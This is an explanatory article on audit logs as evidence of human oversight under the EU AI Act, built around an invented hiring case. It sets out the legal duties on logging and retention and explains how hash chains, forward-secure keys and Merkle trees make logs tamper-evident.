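# Append-only, partitioned audit logs as evidence of human oversight under the EU AI Act

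## An AI-assisted decision and the record it leaves

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk, an approach that the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a short guide to the law's timetable, traces to the Commission's 2021 proposal. The law prohibits some practices and sets detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that employers use for hiring.

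Two of those duties require that a high-risk system can record events automatically while it runs and that people can oversee it effectively. The automatic recording produces an audit log, a time-ordered record that lets others check later what happened. Human oversight may leave no other trace, so the log is an obvious place to start when an authority or a court wants to know whether anybody really supervised the system. How much the log can show depends on how engineers built it and on what exactly the reader wants to know.

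### An invented case

The following case is invented. A logistics company advertises for a shift planner and receives 240 applications. It uses a ranking tool that a software vendor first put on the market in January 2028. The tool scores each application out of 100, ranks them all and recommends which ones to reject. One application scores 41 and ranks 188th, and the tool recommends rejecting it. A recruiter sees the recommendation on her screen and confirms it, and the company sends a rejection letter the same evening. Seven months later, on 20 October 2028, the applicant complains that no human ever considered the application.

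The log might hold six events for this case, all of them carrying the case number APP-7315:

| Event | Time (2028) | Actor | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application received | 14 March, 16:40:22 | Applicant, through the careers site | A-5520 |
| Model called | 20 March, 02:00:03 | Company's HR system | M-90311 |
| Score returned (41, rank 188, reject) | 20 March, 02:00:05 | Ranking tool, version 3.2 | M-90312 |
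| Case shown to recruiter | 20 March, 10:14:07 | Company's HR system | R-2207 |
| Recruiter confirms | 20 March, 10:14:19 | Recruiter 07 | R-2208 |
| Letter sent | 20 March, 18:00:00 | Company's HR system | A-6004 |

An event is something that happens, such as the recruiter pressing a button. The log is where software writes an entry about it. The Act's record-keeping rule (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) blurs the two in the phrase "events (logs)", and its list of definitions (*Article 3*, European Commission) includes neither term. The distinction matters because software may not record an event, or may write an entry about something that never happened.

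If the company's log is append-only, software can add entries at the end but cannot change or remove earlier ones through the log's normal operation. An administrator with direct access to the storage may still be able to rewrite an old entry. A stronger design is tamper-evident, meaning that a checker can detect a later change even if nothing prevented it. Such designs usually use a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns an entry of any length into 256 bits, usually printed as 64 characters. If somebody changes the applicant's score from 41 to 47, the new fingerprint will not match the old one. Anyone who kept the old fingerprint can tell that the entry has changed, but not who changed it or why.

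The letters in the last column of the table stand for partitions. Busy systems often split a log into several sequences, each with its own order, and a field called the partition key decides which sequence an event goes to. Here the key is the type of event, so applications and letters go to partition A, the model's work to M and the review to R. The number gives the entry's place in its partition. Because M-90311 and M-90312 are in the same partition, a reader knows which of them the software wrote first. No such numbering links M-90312 to R-2207. The reader has to infer that the tool returned its score before the recruiter saw the case by comparing times from two clocks, possibly on machines belonging to different companies. The order is not in dispute here because the entries are eight hours apart, but it might be if the gap were half a second.

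The case number, APP-7315, links the six entries. It is a correlation identifier, a value that the software copies into all the events of a case so that a reader can find and join them. Without it, an investigator would have to work out which of 240 scores from the same night belonged to this applicant.

R-2208, the approval record, matters most to the complaint. An approval record shows that a named person accepted, changed or rejected an AI output. This one identifies the person only as "Recruiter 07", so the company also needs a staff list from March 2028 that shows who 07 was. If the recruiter had invited the applicant to an interview despite the recommendation, the entry would have recorded an override, a human decision that departs from the system's output. The Act contains little about entries of this kind. Article 12 requires logs to identify the people who verify results, but only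 for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, and this requirement does not cover recruitment tools.

### The vendor, the company and the authority

The Act assigns duties by legal role, and two roles matter most here. The vendor is the provider because it developed the system and placed it on the market under its own name. The logistics company is the deployer because it uses the system under its authority. A company that built its own ranking tool and put it into service under its own name would be both. The recruiter works for the deployer and holds neither role herself. The deployer is responsible for how it organised her work.

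The Act classes a system as high-risk if it belongs to one of the uses listed in Annex III, subject to some exceptions, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. The annex, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples for companies, describes a tool very close to the invented one. It compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores and rankings, which recruiters can override. The Commission still classes it as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision. A tool like this therefore remains high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. Tools that only schedule interviews, or that sort the information in CVs into a searchable database, are not high-risk, because they have no material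 influence on who gets the job.

These examples are guidance and could still change. IDPC's *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, presented the Commission's wider guidelines on the subject as a draft in May 2026. However, the final version seems very unlikely to exclude candidate-ranking tools from the high-risk category, because the annex describes them so plainly.

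The high-risk duties do not apply yet. For recruitment tools, they were due to apply on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its preamble attributes the change to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The substance of the duties stayed largely the same, and the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the underlying obligations, such as risk management and technical documentation, as unchanged.

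The vendor's launch date in the invented case matters because, under the amended Act, a high-risk system already on the market before the new date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) According to the preamble, one unit lawfully sold before that date is enough to extend this exemption to later units of the same type and model. If the vendor had launched in 2027 and left the design alone, the logistics company could have bought its copy in 2028 and had no duty under the Act to keep these logs. Some of the hiring tools in use in 2028 will presumably be exempt for the same reason.

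The market surveillance authority is the national body mainly responsible for checking that AI systems in use comply with the Act, and it can demand documents and logs. Its name comes from product law. The Act is built on the system the EU already uses to check goods on its market, which helps explain why the phrase "placing on the market" applies even to software that ranks people.

Deployers must keep the automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control" (wording as reproduced by activeMind.legal). If the company deletes its logs from 20 March after the six-month minimum, on 20 September, it will have none left when the applicant writes in October. And if the ranking tool runs on the vendor's servers, the M partition may never have been under the company's control. The company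 could then produce an entry showing that its recruiter confirmed something, but the vendor would hold the score she confirmed.

### Who would read the log

The recruiter's manager wants to know whether her staff are doing the job properly, so she looks across cases rather than at APP-7315 in particular. She checks how many recommendations recruiter 07 overrode that morning, how many the recruiter confirmed, and how quickly.

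The vendor wants to know whether the tool behaves as it should. Article 12 requires logs that help identify risks and monitor the system after its sale, among other purposes. The vendor could do much of this with the M partition alone, without knowing the applicant's name. But how often recruiters disagree with the scores is probably one of the more useful things it could learn, and the company holds those entries in the R partition.

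An authority would ask whether the vendor and the company each met their duties, which for the company include assigning oversight to competent people. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that companies tend to point to an organisational chart. It says the evidence consists of the named reviewer, their authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. R-2208 names the reviewer but contains none of the rest. A body that enforces equal treatment law might want the same material to see whether the tool ranks women or disabled applicants lower. Under the amended Act, such a body sends its request to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the vendor or the company where necessary.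 The equal treatment body also keeps any powers other laws give it to ask the vendor or the company directly.

A court hearing the applicant's claim considers only that case. It needs to establish what happened on the morning of 20 March and decide whether the company's own file is good enough evidence to prefer over the applicant's account.

The applicant has the simplest question: did anyone look at my application, and why did they turn it down? The applicant is also likely to have the least access to the answer. Deployers must inform people who are subject to AI-assisted decisions, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*, but a notice that AI played a part does not give the applicant a copy of the log.

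### Four questions about the same six entries

All these readers might ask whether the log is reliable and mean different things by it. At least four separate questions hide in that word:

1. Has anyone altered the record since the software wrote it?
2. Is the record complete?
3. Was it true at the moment of writing?
4. Does it show that a person exercised judgement?

Someone could alter an existing record. The log shows 12 seconds between the case appearing on the recruiter's screen and her confirmation. Suppose that after the complaint arrives, somebody at the company changes the display time in R-2207 from 10:14:07 to 10:04:07. Editing that one digit makes 12 seconds look like more than ten minutes of careful reading. Hashes are good at exposing such edits, provided that someone other than the person who altered the record holds the earlier hashes.

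They help much less when an entry was never written. Suppose the HR system called the model twice that night, got a score of 63 and then 41, and logged only the second call. Every entry in the file would be authentic, and any check for alteration would pass. A jump in the numbering from M-90311 to M-90313 would show that an entry was missing, but only if the software had given that entry a number.

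An entry can also be wrong from the start. R-2207 is supposed to mean that the recruiter saw the case. In many systems, an entry like that only shows that a server sent a page to a browser, where it may have sat in a background tab while the recruiter was away. Or a colleague may have pressed the button on a computer where recruiter 07 was still logged in. An append-only log preserves a false entry just as reliably as a true one. It may even make the problem worse, because a reader who hears that nobody can tamper with the log may assume its contents are correct.

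Suppose the file passes all three tests, so Recruiter 07 was at her desk, saw the case and pressed the button 12 seconds later. She may still not have exercised any judgement. People who work with automated advice are prone to automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Someone who does this leaves the same approval record as someone who thinks hard and agrees. The European Commission is plainly aware of the problem, since one of its examples is a background-check tool for which "human review is formally part of the process", while in practice the tool's output heavily influences which candidates advance.

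The 12 seconds are some evidence of how carefully the recruiter reviewed the application. At that pace she would get through all 240 applications in 48 minutes, which suggests a cursory review. But 12 seconds would be enough if the job required a certificate and the applicant had ticked the box for not having one. To tell these situations apart, a reader would need information that none of the six entries contains: what was on the screen, whether the recruiter could open the full application, whether she had the time and authority to disagree with the tool, and what she did with the other 239 cases.

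## What EU law says about logs and human oversight

Article 12 of the AI Act sets out what a high-risk system must be able to record, and Article 14 sets out what a person overseeing it must be able to do. Articles 13, 18, 19 and 26 divide the remaining duties between the vendor and the company that uses the system.

The text of all six articles has not changed since 2024. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 lists its changes in order, going from Article 11 to Article 17 and then to Articles 25 and 27. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the combined text. The amendments could still reduce these duties for AI in regulated products. A new Article 2(13), which does not cover recruitment tools, allows limits on the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law already gives equivalent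 protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those limits.

### What the system must be able to record

Under Article 12(1), high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. This is a product requirement, so it falls on the provider, who must ensure under Article 16 that the system complies. The lifetime is how long the system must be able to record events, not how long the logs must be stored. However, *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on the Commission's Futurium discussion site, describes the Act as requiring providers to keep records over the system's lifetime.

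Article 12 does not require anyone to switch logging on. The retention rules cover logs the system has generated, so a company that disabled logging would have nothing to retain. This gap is probably smaller than it looks, because Article 26(1) requires deployers to use the system according to its instructions, and a vendor can close the gap by instructing them to leave logging on.

Article 12(2) limits the events to those relevant for three purposes, and the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen gives an example of each. The first is identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, as when a recruitment filter starts rejecting everyone from one region. This purpose also covers substantial modifications, roughly changes that the vendor did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affect compliance or alter the system's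 purpose. The second is supporting the vendor's monitoring after sale, which might reveal that a hospital's triage system performs worse on busy night shifts. The third is letting the deployer monitor the system in operation. For example, a bank's logs might show whether staff really assess credit recommendations or just approve them.

The bank example holds only if the logs record who reviewed a decision and when. Article 12 does not require this for credit or recruitment tools.

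### When the log must name the reviewer

Article 12(3)(d) requires logs to identify reviewers, but Article 12(3) applies only to remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must record at least when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input data produced a match, and who verified the result. The last item refers to Article 14(5), under which the deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. (Union or national law can lift the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.) Identifying the reviewers makes sense here because otherwise an authority could not tell whether two people had confirmed a match or one person had confirmed it twice.

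People often mistakenly extend this to every high-risk system. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes an AI tool for finding compliance gaps, lists "operator ID" among the mandatory fields of a log, together with a system ID, a timestamp, an input reference, the output and risk flags. Article 12(2) names none of these fields. Some of them may well be necessary for traceability in a particular system, but anyone who claims this has to show why that system needs them.

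*Engaged AI Governance* (2026), a case study of one company's compliance work, contains a subtler version of the error. The company installed Langfuse, open-source software that traces calls to language models, but counted a remaining gap under Article 12(3)(d) because the software tracked use by customer organisation and not by individual reviewer. The study notes that the provision covers only "certain high-risk systems", but there is no gap unless the company's product performs remote biometric identification. According to the study, tracking individuals would also raise privacy concerns.

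An employer may still have good reason to log names, because it will struggle to show that a competent person reviewed APP-7315 if it cannot say who that person was. But that reason comes from the employer's own duties under Article 26. A vendor does not breach Article 12 merely because its recruitment tool logs no names.

### What the text leaves out

Article 12 does not mention append-only storage, tamper evidence, partitions, correlation identifiers or approvals. An ordinary database table that any administrator can edit could satisfy its wording.

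Article 15 requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance, but that list does not include logs. The requirement is also aimed at outsiders, whereas the person with the best motive to change 10:14:07 to 10:04:07 in the recruiter's file works for the company. Article 17 comes a little closer to requiring tamper protection, as it obliges vendors to have procedures for keeping relevant documentation and information. But it covers the vendor's quality management and sets no technical standard for logs.

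The case for correlation identifiers is stronger, because Article 12(2) requires a level of "traceability" that a log would hardly provide if nobody could group its entries by case. The Act leaves the method to the vendor, so engineers could link the entries another way, for instance by storing all the events of a case together.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 is also mainly a design requirement. The vendor must build the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Some measures go into the product, such as a button for rejecting a recommendation. The vendor may leave others to the deployer, such as having a second recruiter check a sample of rejections, but must identify them before the product goes on the market. The measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use.

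Article 14(4) then lists what the people assigned to oversight must be in a position to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". A log captures these abilities very unevenly:

| Ability under Article 14(4) | What the recruitment log could hold |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice anomalies | Reports of odd results, if recruiters file them in the system |
| Remain aware of automation bias | At most, that the screen displayed a warning |
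| Interpret the output correctly | Whether the recruiter opened the explanation of a score |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | An override, once somebody makes one |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | A stop command, once somebody gives one |

The article requires the vendor only to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, and does not require proof that they resisted it. A vendor could presumably meet much of this requirement with training material and screen design, which leave few traces in an event log.

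Nor does Article 14 require a person to approve each output, with the biometric rule again the exception. The company in the invented case chose to have a recruiter confirm every rejection, or the vendor's instructions told it to. (Data protection law separately restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives employers another reason to involve a person.)

Keeping a log therefore does not seem enough to satisfy Article 14. *Traccia* (2026) comes close to treating it as enough. It describes a governance platform that stores each approval with the reviewers' identities and comments, and it treats this link between an automated decision and its approver as putting the human oversight requirement into operation. But the same link would exist if the recruiter had no training, no time and no button for disagreeing. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues more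 convincingly that a structured record of supervision can be evidence towards Article 14, but that producing it does not discharge the duty. The paper adds that a record can satisfy the letter of the logging rule and still be useless as evidence of oversight. For example, an entry reading "status 3" would be useless if nobody could establish whether 3 means that the recruiter accepted the recommendation or merely opened it.

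A single override is better evidence of human oversight under Article 14 than any number of confirmations, because it shows that somebody was able to depart from the system's output. A log with no overrides would look the same whether the recruiters agreed with the tool or the override button did not work.

### Instructions, competent people and monitoring

Article 13 requires the vendor to give the company instructions for use that describe the human oversight measures, including the technical aids for interpreting outputs. Where relevant, the instructions must also explain how deployers can properly collect, store and interpret the logs. If the vendor never explains that R-2207 records when a server sent a page, the company may tell a court in good faith that it records when the recruiter read the application.

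In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software and compliance teams on questions that recruitment vendors can use to check themselves against Articles 9 to 15. They looked at tools built on another company's general-purpose model. The vendor of such a tool may be unable to get the technical details it needs to demonstrate compliance. The deployer may then struggle to oversee the tool meaningfully, and even a perfect log of the recruiter's clicks would not help much.

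Article 26(2) requires the company to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This is stricter than the general rule on AI literacy in Article 4. Since the 2026 amendments softened that rule, companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Meeting the general rule is not enough for recruiter 07, because Article 26(2) makes her competence a condition of giving her the oversight role. Article 26(3) leaves the company free to organise its resources when implementing the vendor's oversight measures. The Act sets no minimum review time or maximum number of cases per hour.

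Under Article 26(5), the company must also monitor how the system operates on the basis of the instructions. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may endanger applicants' rights, it must inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. Logs are an obvious source for this monitoring. A company that stored them but never looked at them would probably fail its monitoring duty, even though it met its retention duty.

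### Six months for logs, ten years for documents

Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, places almost the same duty on vendors for the logs they control. Other EU or national law can change either period. Financial institutions that are subject to internal governance rules under EU financial services law keep the logs as part of the documentation that law requires.

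Six months is only a minimum, and the period appropriate to the system's intended purpose may be longer. For recruitment, the time limit for an applicant's claim seems an obvious guide, but it varies widely between countries. A rejected applicant in Germany generally has two months to assert a claim for compensation under the equal treatment act, while in France the limit for discrimination claims in employment is five years. An employer that deletes all its logs after six months therefore has a fairly low risk of lacking them when a claim arrives in Germany, but a much higher risk in France.

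Logs that contain names or applicants' details are personal data, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids keeping such data longer than necessary. As datenschutz notizen points out, the AI Act's six-month minimum retention period gives employers a statutory reason to keep the logs that long. After that, they need to justify the period themselves.

Article 18 requires the vendor to keep documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. This covers the technical file, the quality management papers, the EU declaration of conformity and, where a conformity assessment body was involved, its decisions and the changes it approved. Operating logs are not on the list, and deployers have no duty under this article. People sometimes apply the ten-year period to logs, perhaps partly because the technical file includes *test* logs from the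 system's development. The file must also include an assessment of the human oversight measures the system needs. In the invented case, the vendor must therefore keep its analysis of how recruiters should supervise the tool until January 2038, but the record of how one of them actually did so may be deleted in September 2028.

### How much Article 12 implies

People who agree on the wording of Article 12 still disagree about how much a vendor has to log. On a minimal reading, the vendor must keep a working record of what the AI system did, in any form the vendor chooses. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) supports this reading on design, concluding that the Act prescribes outcomes such as traceability and leaves the architecture open. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty and bases its case for richer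 records on Article 14 instead. For the ranking tool, entries M-90311 and M-90312 might be enough.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, calls logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors "conformance-insufficient" for workflows that combine people and high-risk AI. It argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody exercised, rather than from a bad output, and that a system-level log contains no trace of either cause. It proposes a schema that would record details including oversight checkpoints and who owned the final decision.

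Others want to extend the article differently, towards records that outsiders can trust. The Futurium post holds that the real test of a log is whether someone outside the company can believe it without having to trust the company. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, written by the developer of a tool that signs and chains log entries, goes further and predicts that any implementation along those lines "will satisfy what Article 12 is getting at". That can't be right as it stands, because signing every entry will not bring a log into line with Article 12 if the log leaves out the events that matter.

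Article 12(2) requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and that phrase should settle most questions about what the system must log. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the vendor intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as set out in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The vendor's sales material therefore helps determine what its product has to log.

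Suppose the ranking tool's instructions describe it as an aid for recruiters, who decide on every recommended rejection. This is the usual arrangement, and Punzi and colleagues end their model of a recruitment pipeline with a final decision by HR professionals. Under those instructions, the recruiter's decision is one of the conditions under which the vendor says the tool works. If the log records nothing after the score, neither the vendor nor the company can use it to check whether that condition is met. The minimal reading looks too narrow here, at least where recruiters work on a screen that the vendor supplies.

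The ICML paper also has problems. Article 12(2) concerns the traceability of "the functioning of a high-risk AI system", and a recruiter's understanding of her role is not obviously part of how the system functions. In Article 12(3), the legislators explicitly required logs to identify reviewers, but only for biometric identification. That provision sets a minimum for one kind of system, so it doesn't make human actions irrelevant for others, but it makes it very hard to find an implied duty to log names in recruitment.

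The paper also offers little evidence for such a broad claim. It uses a synthetic hiring workflow and the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a customer relied on wrong fare information from an airline's chatbot. Customer service chatbots are not on the Act's high-risk list, and no human reviewed this one's answers before the customer saw them. The examples illustrate how an interaction can go wrong, but they cannot establish how often high-risk systems fail in this way, and whether the extra events are "relevant" under Article 12(2) depends on that frequency.

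The most defensible position is probably that a tool sold as support for human decisions should be able to log whether the person accepted, changed or rejected its output, if that happens inside the product. It would not have to log the person's name or follow a particular schema, and a tool sold for a use without case-by-case review would have a lighter logging duty. This gives vendors an awkward incentive not to promise careful human review in their marketing, because that promise would increase their logging duty.

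No authority has settled the point. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) announced further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, but also stated that such guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What a stronger record gains under eIDAS

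A company that builds a better log than Article 12 requires may benefit from a different law, the eIDAS Regulation (Regulation (EU) No 910/2014). It governs electronic signatures, timestamps and similar services, and a 2024 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2024/1183, added electronic ledgers. The regulation gives particular importance to "qualified" services, but a company cannot make its own log qualified just by engineering it well, because a national authority must supervise the provider and grant it that status.

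Two presumptions matter for audit logs. Under Article 41, a court must presume that the date and time on a qualified timestamp are accurate and that the data attached to it have not changed. Under Article 45k, it must presume that the records in a qualified electronic ledger are intact and in a unique, accurate chronological order. To qualify, a ledger must also establish where its records came from and make any later change immediately detectable.

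Suppose the company's HR system had sent a hash of R-2208 to a qualified timestamp service one second after the recruiter confirmed. If the applicant alleged that somebody rewrote the entry in October, the court would presume that nobody had unless the applicant proved otherwise. Without the timestamp, the company could still submit its log, but it would have to persuade the judge by other means that the entry was genuine. The regulation prevents courts from rejecting a timestamp or ledger solely because it is electronic or not qualified.

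The presumptions cover time, order and integrity, but not whether an entry is true. Similarly, *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) points out that a valid signature on a record of an AI agent's work does not show that the record includes every relevant fact or that its claims are correct. A late timestamp is even weaker evidence, because if somebody edits R-2207 before the company has it timestamped, the presumption of integrity applies to the edited version.

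If partitions M and R were two separate qualified ledgers, a court would presume that the records within each were in the right order. Article 45k, as worded, doesn't extend this presumption to the order of records between ledgers. To show that the score came before the recruiter's review, the company would do better to have qualified timestamps on both entries.

### The recruitment file in month seven

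By the time the applicant complains, on 20 October 2028, the six-month minimum has run out. If six months was an appropriate period, this is what the rules require to exist that day:

| Record | Who has to keep it | Position on 20 October 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Score and recommendation (M-90312) | Vendor or company, to the extent each controls it | May be gone |
| Recruiter's confirmation (R-2208) | Company, if the AI system generated the entry | May be gone, possibly since March |
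| Technical documentation, including the oversight assessment | Vendor | Must exist until January 2038 |
| Proof of the recruiter's training and authority | Company needs it to show compliance with Article 26(2) | The Act sets no form or period |

The second row depends on the wording of Article 26(6), which covers logs "automatically generated by that high-risk AI system". In the invented case, the ranking tool generated the score, but the company's own HR system wrote the entries about the recruiter. Read literally, the article did not cover R-2208, the most important record for the applicant's complaint, and the company could have deleted it the day after the decision without breaching the article. If the vendor had sold the review screen as part of the ranking tool, the same entry would fall under the six-month rule.

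The company still has obligations after it deletes the logs. EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* summarises Articles 85 and 86 as allowing affected people to complain to a market surveillance authority and to obtain explanations of individual decisions based on Annex III systems. Under Article 86, the company would have to explain the tool's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Without the score and the confirmation, it could describe its normal process but would have great difficulty explaining what happened to this application.

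## What cryptography can prove about an append-only log

Suppose the logistics company did keep its entries and gives the file to the applicant's lawyer in October 2028. She suspects that somebody changed the display time in R-2207 from 10:14:07 to 10:04:07. Cryptography can settle that question, but only if someone outside the company holds part of the evidence. Engineers arrive at a design that does this in several steps, each of which stops an attack that the simpler design allowed.

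### Permissions

The weakest append-only log is a database table whose permissions let the HR system add rows but not change or delete them. This stops a recruiter from editing R-2207 through the software, and it also stops a hacker who controls only the HR application.

Withdrawing permission to edit the log does not stop the database administrator, who can restore the permission, make the edit and withdraw the permission again. Anyone who controls the operating system can change the database's files directly, and whoever runs the backups can restore an altered copy. In a company with a few hundred staff, one person may hold all of these roles.

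A more elaborate log has the same weakness if it runs entirely on one machine. For *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built a cryptographic log of what AI agents do on a person's own computer. The design protects the record from the agents, but Zhang concedes that a user with full control of the machine could stop the program, edit the stored data and rebuild the log's hashes.

### Hash chains

A hash chain ties each entry to the one before it. The software calculates every new hash from the previous hash and the new entry:

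`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || record_i)`

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, the two bars mean that two pieces of data are joined end to end, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, uses this formula in a system that decides which actions an AI agent may take. Shaw's software writes every entry in a standard format before hashing it, because one extra space would produce a different hash and look like tampering.

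Take three consecutive entries from the R partition. These hashes are invented and only four characters long:

| Entry | Hash on 20 March | Hash if R-2207 reads 10:04:07 |
|---|---|---|
| R-2207, case shown at 10:14:07 | 7f3a | b804 |
| R-2208, recruiter confirms at 10:14:19 | c19e | 1d6c |
| R-2209, next case shown at 10:14:21 | 52d0 | e377 |

If somebody edits R-2207 and leaves the stored hashes alone, a checker who recalculates the first hash gets b804 where the file has 7f3a. Replacing 7f3a with b804 only moves the problem down a row, because c19e followed from 7f3a. Deleting R-2208 or swapping two entries breaks the chain in the same way. (All this assumes that nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash.)

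The editor can get round this by replacing all three hashes and every later one. Computing the hashes requires no secret, so an administrator could rebuild a chain of a million entries on a laptop in seconds. The new chain would pass the check, which only tests whether the entries and hashes are consistent with each other.

A single hash held outside the company can expose a rebuilt chain. Suppose the company had emailed 52d0 to an outside auditor on the evening of 20 March. The rebuilt chain has e377 at R-2209 instead, so the auditor would see that something at or before that entry had changed. The emailed hash does not protect later entries, and it is useless if nobody compares it with the log. Crosby and Wallach (2009) say in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that a log is not tamper-evident if its operator knows which summaries nobody will check.

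### Forward-secure keys and write-once storage

Some logging machines can contact an outsider only occasionally, so an attacker who takes over such a machine between contacts could rewrite everything logged since the last one. Schneier and Kelsey (1999) designed a log for this situation in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*. The conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the example of an electronic wallet that connects to a bank now and then.

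Their log combines a hash chain with a secret key that changes after every entry. The machine and a trusted computer elsewhere first agree on a starting key, A_0. For each entry, the machine then does three things:

1. It uses the current key to calculate an authentication code for the latest value in the hash chain. Nobody can produce the right code without the key.
2. It hashes the key to get the next one, so that A_(j+1) = H(A_j).
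3. It erases the old key.

Nobody can feasibly run a hash function backwards, so an attacker who breaks in at noon and finds the noon key cannot work out the 10:14 key and use it to forge a new version of R-2207. Cryptographers call this forward security. The attacker can still write false entries from noon onwards or delete old ones. The trusted computer has A_0, so it can recalculate every key and discover that entries are missing or wrong.

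Forward security works better against an outside intruder than against a dishonest owner, who could keep a copy of A_0. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces an email in which Kelsey makes a similar point, that these logs work only if the logging machine is honest when it writes them. Forward security could still help in the recruitment case, because nobody had much reason to change R-2207 until the applicant complained. If the software really had erased the March keys, a manager who thought of the edit in October would no longer have the keys needed to hide it. But the lawyer has no direct way to check that the software erased them.

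Schneier and Kelsey also point out that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion. Hashes can reveal that R-2208 is gone, but keeping it available to read takes hardware that can write data only once. They suggest a recordable CD or even a paper printout.

Many write-once products enforce the rule in software on ordinary disks, so someone with full administrative and physical access may be able to bypass it. Even with a true write-once disk, the company can still write a cleaned-up version of the March log to a new disk and hand that over. The lawyer would still need a hash from outside the company to tell which disk was the original.

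### Merkle trees

A hash chain is hard for an outsider to check. To confirm that R-2208 belongs to the chain that produced the auditor's hash, the lawyer would need every entry between R-2208 and that hash, including other applicants' data. Crosby and Wallach calculated that proving a randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million might take 800 MB of data with a hash chain. Their own design, which uses a Merkle tree, needed about 3 KB. In a Merkle tree, the software hashes the entries, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left.

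Take the eight entries from R-2201 to R-2208 and call their hashes H1 to H8. H12 is the hash of H1 and H2 joined together, and the other names follow the same pattern:

```
                   root
              /            \
         H1234              H5678
        /     \            /     \
     H12       H34      H56       H78
     / \       / \      / \       / \
   H1   H2   H3   H4  H5   H6   H7   H8
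```

The root depends on all eight entries. Suppose the auditor received this root on 20 March. In October the company gives the lawyer R-2208 together with H7, H56 and H1234. This is an inclusion proof, and she checks it as follows:

1. She hashes R-2208 to get H8.
2. She joins H7 and H8 and hashes them to get H78.
3. She joins H56 and H78 and hashes them to get H5678.
4. She joins H1234 and H5678 and hashes them to get the root.

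If her result matches the auditor's root, R-2208 was in the log on 20 March in exactly this form. She does not need to read any other entry to check this. For a changed R-2208 to pass the check, the company would have to find three other hashes that led to the same root, which is infeasible with a sound hash function.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. For a million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 640 bytes, which is also the figure in the manual for Quipu-Log, an audit-log project. Zhang measured 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, for a log of 10,000 entries, which fits the same rule.

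A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor received one root when the log had six entries and another when it had eight. The company sends H1234, H56 and H78. The auditor hashes H1234 and H56 together, which should give the six-entry root. Then he hashes H56 with H78, and H1234 with the result, which should give the eight-entry root. Both calculations use the same H1234 and H56, so the first six entries must be the same in both trees. If the company changed R-2207 in October, no consistency proof could link its new tree to the eight-entry root from March. A consistency proof for a log of a million entries needs at most 21 hashes.

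The hashes in a proof can leak information about other people. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, warns that hashing does not hide data that is easy to guess. If the lawyer knew everything about a neighbouring entry except the time of day, she could try all 86,400 seconds and see which one produced the right hash. The usual fix is to add a long random value to every entry before hashing it.

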